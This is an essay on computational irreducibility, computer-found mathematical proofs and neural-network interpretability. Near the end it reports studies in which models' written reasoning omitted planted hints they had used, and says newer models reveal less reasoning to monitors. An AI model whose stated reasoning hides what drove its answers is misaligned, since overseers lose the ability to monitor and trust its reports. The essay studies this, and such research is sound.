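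The third question is about shortcuts. One possible shortcut would be a simple machine that reads the binary digits of the row number and gives the colour. Rule 90's digit test needs only two states, "no mismatch yet" and "mismatch". For rule 30's centre column, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) reports that any such machine, reading the lowest digit first, needs at least 8,191 states. This rules out small machines of this kind, but not larger ones or entirely different methods. Even a proof that finding the *n*th cell takes at least *n* steps would allow a method that found the millionth cell 500,000 times faster than the direct one.

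Failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram himself recalls that until the 1990s people assumed nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way in 1995, although it still takes at least about *n* steps to reach the *n*th digit.

Stephen Wolfram's general reason for expecting irreducibility is a principle he proposed, that most complicated-looking processes are equally sophisticated computations. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that a person or an AI system trying to predict such a process is doing a computation no more sophisticated than the process itself, so it can't expect to skip ahead to the result. The principle is a conjecture, and irreducibility may not follow from it, because two computers may be able to solve exactly the same problems even if one has a much quicker method.

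The best-established case is another of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) describes it as "inherently sequential", which means roughly that sharing the work among many processors would not speed it up much. The paper adds that this depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption. The result is also about the rule's hardest starting rows. Others can be easy to predict, such as an all-white row, which stays white forever.

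### Solutions that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies irreducibility to trained systems. Simple components can produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour. Training tries small changes and keeps those that bring the output closer to the target, whether or not the result is orderly. Since most of the available behaviour is complicated, training will usually end with a complicated computation that happens to give the right output. He argues that we may understand parts of it, but can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what the system does.

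His evidence comes from small systems he calls rule arrays. Each position in a grid can use a different cellular automaton rule, somewhat like each connection in a neural network having its own weight. In one experiment, every position used either rule 4 or rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that started from a single black cell and lasted exactly 50 steps. A program switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It reached the goal, with different solutions on different runs. A few were simple, but most were tangled patterns with no obvious mechanism.

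In another experiment, the position of a black cell in the top row represented a number *x*, and its position in the bottom row was supposed to represent *f*(*x*), where *f* takes the values 0 and 1. After 50,000 random mutations, the array came close to computing the function. Runs with other mutations almost always succeeded too, and Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism.

However, Wolfram also points out that the 50-step task has a simple solution, which uses the second rule at only one position. A lone black cell continues straight down forever under rule 4 but turns white under rule 146. So an array that uses rule 4 everywhere except at one position on the cell's path will keep the pattern alive for exactly as long as we want. He remarks that random mutation normally doesn't find this solution. That may be because it requires a mutation at one exact position, while many complicated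 arrays also last for 50 steps.

An opaque solution is therefore no evidence that a problem lacks a clear one. In another of Wolfram's tasks, which takes one short sentence to state, the program had to build an array that outputs black if any of three inputs is black. Mutation found an array that worked, but it was larger than the smallest one, which Wolfram had found by a systematic search.

The training method matters too. Instead of random mutation, Wolfram tried a procedure that tests every possible single change and makes the best one. Starting from a uniform array, it reached a target lifetime by a route he describes as "mechanical", but it got stuck on the task of computing *f*(*x*). So whether training finds an orderly solution seems to depend on the task, the starting point and the search method. Real networks train by a different method, and the evidence that they favour simple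 rules counts against treating them as random draws from all the solutions that work.

Wolfram also judged the arrays mostly by looking at pictures of them. He did not report a sustained attempt to work out how any of the tangled solutions functioned, so some may contain a mechanism that is hard to see. His premise, irreducibility, concerns how the work of prediction grows as a process runs for longer, while his arrays run for a fixed number of steps and a computer can find their outcome in an instant. They seem to lack a short explanation of why they work, but a lack of shortcuts for predicting long runs doesn't establish that none exists.

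### Asking a coarser question

The main reply to Wolfram is that people rarely need every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10^25 molecules. Each molecule follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the pressure of the gas follows a simple law, *pV* = *nRT*, which relates pressure to volume, temperature and the amount of gas.

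*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) looks for similar laws in cellular automata. Its method, coarse-graining, replaces each block of *N* cells with one coarse cell. This works if running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarsening always gives the same result as coarsening first and then running a new rule for one step.

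Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, coloured black only if all three of its cells were black. The coarse pattern then follows rule 128, in which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black. A run of black coarse cells loses one cell at each end with every step, so anyone can predict, without running either rule, that a run of ten will disappear after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of rule 146. The simple reason is that under rule 146, three black cells in a row can appear only below five black cells in a row. The forecast is exact, but it covers only solid black blocks, not the random-looking detail around them.

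They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, but not for the other 16, which include Rule 30. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to check every way of turning one of the 256 rules into another with blocks of up to seven cells. Their search found nothing for those 16 either, and it is not known whether larger blocks would work.

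The main result, that some irreducible automata are predictable at a coarse level, is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's only proven case was rule 110, and the predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial. Under rule 110, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we colour that block black and every other block white, the coarse pattern is white from the first step onwards, so we learn almost nothing by predicting it. They also describe an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side without letting them interact. It is irreducible as a whole, and its rule 128 half is easy to predict, but only because they built it that way.

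Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, goes too far in drawing the stronger conclusion that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. A coarse description answers a different question from the original one, so it is useful only if that is what we wanted to know. For example, we can use the gas law to calculate the pressure in a room, but not to predict where one molecule will be in a minute.

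Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems contain regularities. He calls them "pockets of computational reducibility" and thinks every such system has infinitely many. Rule 30 has some at its edges. In the drawing, the runs of black cells at the right-hand edge are 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1 and 6 cells long in successive rows. Rowland (2006) proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that this sequence continues in a nested pattern. Diagonal lines of cells parallel to that edge also repeat, but the 54th repeats only every 4,194,304 rows, and the centre column crosses diagonals farther and farther from the edge as it descends.

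Trained networks can find some of these pockets. Wolfram trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then had it continue new patterns. It usually got the simple parts right but only roughly matched the complicated ones. This was a single network, and its errors were still dropping suddenly from time to time, so more training might have revealed more. The disagreement between Wolfram and his critics is therefore mostly about how often the pockets contain the answers people need.

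### Being unable to predict is different from being unable to explain

Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, stresses that irreducible behaviour is deterministic, even though nobody can predict it without simulating it. In rule 30, we can explain the colour of any cell from the three cells above it. The centre cell in the sixth row of the drawing is black because the cell above it is black and the one above and to its left is white. Those cells can be explained in the same way, all the way back to the first black cell. For the centre cell in row one million, the full chain would include at least half a million cells, which is too many for anyone to survey, but the rule still explains each step.

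Chaos creates a different gap between explaining a process and predicting it. One example is to start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Each step is easy to explain, but an error of one part in a million in the starting number doubles every time and is as large as the whole range after 20 steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) describes this limit as a prediction horizon.

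This process has a shortcut for someone who knows the starting number exactly. Doubling moves its binary digits one place to the left, so the result after a million steps is the starting number without its first million binary digits. A process can therefore be chaotic without being irreducible. With rule 30, we know the starting row perfectly, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. For most chaotic systems in physics, scientists know the laws and can give the cause of each step, but they still have to compute the distant outcome, and measurement errors limit how far ahead that computation is useful.

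It is also possible to predict a result without explaining it. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column, so anyone can immediately look up the colour of cell 700 million. The list doesn't explain why the cell has that colour.

We can predict what the tangled 50-step arrays do and trace the cause of every cell, but we can't say what would happen if the task changed. In the simple array, we can make the pattern last for 60 steps by moving the one exceptional position ten rows down. With a tangled array, we would probably have to start the search again.

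## What do proofs found by computers show about understanding?

Mathematics also has results that people can check but struggle to explain. A proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a statement, because every step follows from earlier ones, but they also want it to show why the statement is true. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, note that in the past a proof tended to do both, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated one without first understanding some of the ideas behind it. People can now use computers to produce such proofs without that understanding.

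### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours to fill in a map of English counties so that no two neighbours matched. The four-colour theorem states that four are enough for any flat map in which every country is in one piece.

Alfred Kempe published an easy-to-follow proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible. By a result of Euler's, it has a country with at most five neighbours. If we take that country out, four colours are enough for the rest, and we only have to find a colour for the missing one.

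A country is easy to colour if its neighbours use only three of the four colours. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order, we start from the red one and mark every country we can reach through red and green countries alone. If this chain does not reach the green neighbour, we swap red and green along it, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. We can then swap blue and yellow along the blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour, which frees blue.

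Kempe used similar swaps for five neighbours, and his proof was elegant and readable but wrong. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* recounts that 11 years passed before Percy Heawood noticed that the five-neighbour swaps could leave two neighbouring countries the same colour.

To repair the argument, mathematicians replaced the country with five neighbours with a long list of larger patterns. The smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain a pattern on the list, but it can't contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a list and used a computer to check every pattern on it. Cook gives the number of patterns as 1,834 in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, and a later version had 1,482.

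The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem was not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician could read through and check the whole proof. Anyone who accepted it was partly trusting a machine, much as a chemist trusts an instrument. Some people also feared that a malfunction, such as a power surge, had made the computer miss a pattern that would have invalidated the proof. The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the unease came less from doubt than from a desire to understand.

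Later events mostly support Thurston. In 1997 another team cut the list to 633 patterns, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with Coq, a program that checks every logical step. If doubt had been the main problem, these checks would have solved it. But according to Cook, although everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, nobody has found a proof that lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

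People can follow the proof's strategy, which fits in a paragraph, but they lack a single reason that covers all the patterns. The obstacle seems to be that the proof has too many parts to survey. If so, a shorter explanation may still exist.

### What the newest proof makes clearer

Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, proved the theorem again using 8,202 patterns, about 13 times as many as in 1997. To see what they gained, give each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. On a globe covered by *n* countries, with exactly three meeting at every corner, Euler's formula implies that there are 3*n* − 6 borders. Each border separates two countries, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 6*n* − 12, and the scores add up to

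6*n* − (6*n* − 12) = 12

Because the total is positive, some countries must have positive scores. The older proofs shared out the scores among nearby countries and found a pattern from the list near any country whose score was still positive. This guarantees one pattern somewhere on the map. But the total is only 12 even for a map of a million countries, so most of the map can be "flat", with scores of zero. Inoue and colleagues show that patterns also occur in large flat regions, so the number of separate places where a map can be simplified grows in proportion to its size.

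This is a gain in understanding, and it has a practical use. A program can now simplify a map in many places at once, so the number of steps needed to colour *n* countries grows like *n* log *n* instead of *n*². For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026) has since reduced the number to a multiple of *n*. Similar flat regions occur on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, so the method may help prove colouring theorems there too.

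The new proof doesn't make it clearer why four colours are enough. Inoue and colleagues write that no human needs to look at the patterns. Their programs handle more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups, which takes a couple of hours on a powerful computer. They wrote the rest of the argument for people to read, but it has no formal check like the one from 2005. The newest proof is therefore harder to survey than the older ones, yet it explains something they don't. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

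### Arguments found by language models

Appel and Haken's computer carried out checks that people had designed, but in 2026 language models found whole arguments, some of them easy to read. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro took less than a page to solve a problem of Paul Erdős's that people had tried to solve for 60 years. The mathematician Jared Lichtman called the solution a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God writes the most elegant proofs. Another model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about loops in networks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that this proof is also short and mostly combines methods people had already tried.

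Even a fairly short proof can be hard to follow. In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes receiving a proof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that settled a problem they had posed in 2015. The proof was more than seven pages long, and they could not see the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in their head. They decided it would be easier to prove the result themselves, and did so in two pages, with a slightly stronger conclusion. Knowing the answer in advance helped, and people usually find their own proofs easier to follow, but the shorter proof shows that the problem did not need seven pages.

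People have also built on AI results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs.

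One of the results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard to solve even approximately. It came with a Lean proof, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction and compared the paper to something written by a person on psychedelics.

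Experts made faster progress with another result from the same release, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that certain numbers, called zeros, all lie on one line. These zeros determine how closely the primes follow their expected distribution. Mathematicians already knew that each zero is less than 1/2 away from the line, and the weaker version puts them all within some fixed distance smaller than 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October, 13 days after the release, that experts had unpacked the proof and were starting to learn what it could mean. The proof introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that two of those experts had pioneered, which probably helped.

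### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Mathematicians checked it in a day, though Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they usually take months to check a major proof.

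The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. First, experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, to confirm that it was correct. Second, dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled without errors. Third, two tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not an altered one. Fourth, several independent programs checked every logical step.

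The last check matters because Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to reject bad steps, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that discoveries of such bugs spiked in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Two of the programs used on the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

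None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put the one on this hypothesis last. An initial look suggested that it draws on a great deal of modern number theory. The best-digested result, about the motion of fluids, has a proof people can read. Alpöge helped write that one too, so whether an AI-assisted proof is readable depends partly on how much work people put into explaining it.

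*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the Riemann proof would run to about 60,000 pages, which would take someone reading ten pages a day more than 16 years. Alpöge first said it would be more than 250,000 pages, but later called that a joke. He suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

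On the same day, a mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Do machine-checked proofs weaken understanding?

Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, contrasts "official" mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms, with a "secret" human part that includes the mental techniques mathematicians use to extend the official part. Physics World reports his view that checking AI proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them, because people can't always follow a Lean proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a certified answer doesn't really solve a problem unless it comes with a proof people can understand. But they also recognize that a grand idea without a complete proof can hold others back,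 as critics once said of some of Thurston's work.

François Charton, an engineer at the mathematics company AxiomMath, thinks formal proofs can be a source of explanations. He argues that software can translate human proofs into Lean and Lean proofs into sketches that a mathematician can use.

De Toffoli and Duede undervalue certainty. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". All of these are now established, even though nobody yet understands why the hypothesis holds.

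Charton is right that a formal proof is good material to work with, because a computer can check whether it still works after someone removes a step or substitutes a simpler one. But a readable account may not match the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. People have to check a written proof of this kind separately, as they do a post-hoc explanation.

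Many people who work on formal proofs share Bessis's aim. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, wrote that he and his colleagues were never satisfied with formalization alone, and that if automated systems ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible ones. The harder problem is finding people to explain the proofs, because credit usually goes to whoever proves a result first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists rushing to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Someone who spends years making the Riemann proof readable won't be the first to prove it. A formal proof may therefore leave people with less reason to try to understand a theorem, even though it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

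### Can a short theorem lack a readable proof?

People have made some opaque proofs readable, but these cases are not a fair sample, because people tend to work on the proofs they think they can simplify. The four-colour theorem still has no proof that a person can check unaided, 50 years after it was first proved with a computer.

For some theorems, even the shortest proof is vastly longer than the statement. If a computable formula could use the length of a statement to set a limit on the length of its shortest proof, for a consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this, so no such formula exists, even one that allows extremely long proofs.

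Logicians can construct a statement that can be proved, but only by proofs too long for anyone to read. One example amounts to "This statement has no proof from these axioms shorter than 10^100 symbols." If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and a computer could refute it by checking that proof, so the axioms would contradict themselves. If the axioms are consistent, then, the statement is true. The axioms also prove it, since a computer could in principle check every shorter candidate and find that none works. But every proof has at least 10^100 symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

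Yet we explained why the statement is true in only a few lines, because we assumed that the axioms are consistent, which can't be proved from the axioms themselves. A theorem may therefore have only unreadable proofs from one set of axioms but a simple explanation from a stronger set. Some theorems will still have only enormously long proofs from the stronger set, but nobody has shown that the four-colour theorem, the Riemann hypothesis or any other statement that mathematicians set out to prove must lack a readable proof.

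## How much of what a neural network does can be put into human terms?

Arguments from principle, such as Rao's and Cheng's, are about complete accounts of a system, and they don't settle how much people can explain about a particular network. Researchers can try to find out by looking inside the network, and in an open model they can read every weight, switch parts off and run it again. So far they have explained some of the steps behind particular answers, but not a whole large language model.

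### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. For example, a lender's program might report that Lucie's income added 50 points to her credit score and her postcode took away 30. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare her with a baseline, such as a typical applicant. Both are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between her result and the baseline's. Both are also linear, so if a program just adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had on its own.

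Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, we can't rely on a complete and linear method to do better than guessing at whether raising an input will raise or lower the output.

Suppose the baseline applicant earns 20,000 and Lucie earns 30,000. One program adds 5 points for every extra thousand, so her income adds 50 points. Another adds 10 points for every extra thousand up to 28,000 and subtracts 15 for every thousand above that, which also comes to 50. If the programs only add up separate effects, any complete and linear method must give her income a score of 50 in both. But another thousand would raise her total by 5 points under the first program and lower it by 15 under the second.

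A score of zero can mislead in the same way, because an output may rise and then fall back to where it started. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule did not affect the survival results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. But tests on eight standard datasets showed that the scores can also do badly on average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. A bank can check a counterfactual explanation in the same way.

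*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar result for much simpler functions, in which one group of inputs works together. Suppose a bank lends only to people with both a job and a fixed address. If 1 means a loan and 0 means a refusal, separate scores for the job and the address cannot add up to the right answer in all four cases. The paper's solution is to score groups of inputs together.

### Tracing one answer

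Attribution scores don't show what happens between the input and the output. In a language model, each layer reads from a running total, a long list of numbers, and adds to it. Neurons, the simple units inside the layers, do much of the adding. To find out what a neuron stands for, researchers can collect the passages that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic (2023) wrote that individual neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

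Researchers have trained additional networks to translate the activity of a model's neurons into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a fixed pattern of changes across many neurons, and it often matches something a person can name. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then name its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

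The researchers replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features and added error terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They labelled the features that mattered for this sentence by looking at other texts that activated them, and grouped similar ones. Then they worked out which groups increased the activity of which others. The "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, and the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group. Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" activated "say Austin".

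This was still only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it on that model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced a word that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

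The last test is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also found such a shortcut working alongside the two-step route.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar circuit in the ordinary neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers traced 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in the earlier study. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not alter it. Finding the same steps in a different model makes the account more credible, although the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups the earlier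 study had found.

### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the standard view of neurons was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the essay counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

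The new figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if we count only strong activity and perhaps several if we count weak activity too. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures develop from a single idea. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". But if a chain of associations like this counts as one job, few mixtures will count as more than one.

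*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

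This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron that contributed one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in the next would pass the test.

A good description of a neuron should also predict when it will be active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions, which a second model used to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell from a passage about the *Titanic*. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They accept that some neurons mix concepts.

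The old belief that most neurons are unintelligible now looks wrong, at least for the open models researchers have tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the belief is also wrong for their private designs. Concepts may still overlap elsewhere in a model, which is called superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this happens in the running total between layers but not in the neurons.

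### Why naming the parts is not enough

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, people would still need to know how the neurons affect one another. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuit for a single short question had 257 neurons.

A larger model could take longer to explain even if its neurons are just as easy to label, because it uses more of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each small piece of text to keep their predictions from getting more than 2.9% worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about 20 times as many.

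Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. For example, the method does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, and a crucial step in finding the opposite of "small" in French seemed to depend on that selection.

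Some concepts may be too rare to find. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, who suggested that very rare features might make up most of a network, as a kind of "dark matter" that researchers can't observe.

A label can also be wrong outside the conditions in which someone tested it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it was applied, so no single label for that direction is correct.

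Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour. A network that detects when exactly one of A and B is true might check for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The outputs are identical, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it uses. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined small networks trained on logical tasks like this one, and found that many different circuits and interpretations passed the usual tests. Finding one circuit that works therefore doesn't show that it is the only explanation. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that even where one circuit ends and another begins is not settled.

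Some leading researchers have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work but now focuses on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change by another team. These are decisions about what is most urgent, so they are only weak evidence that a full explanation is unattainable.

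Partial explanations can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), labelled neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Even Cheng, who thinks a complete explanation is impossible, sees value in understanding particular causes inside a model.

### The reasons a model writes down

People can ask a language model how it reached an answer, but its explanation may not match what it computed. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with 36 + 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum as near 92, while another used the memorized fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

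The model's reply correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it does not describe how the model got that answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Because the researchers planted these hints, the figures don't show how often written reasoning is incomplete in ordinary use.

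Newer models may reveal less, because they can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that models can report on only a small, privileged set of their internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If that is right, a model's account of its reasoning could be accurate and still leave out most of what produced the answer.

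### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

A machine might also use concepts that people don't have. Chess is a good place to look for them, because programs play far better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its internal activity.

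In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts missing from human play. They compared the move sequences AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for directions in its internal activity that separated the two. They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and dropped the 97.6% of candidates that did not meet their conditions. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

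In the experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
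| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

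Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But a net gain of 11 puzzles, with that split between concepts, implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

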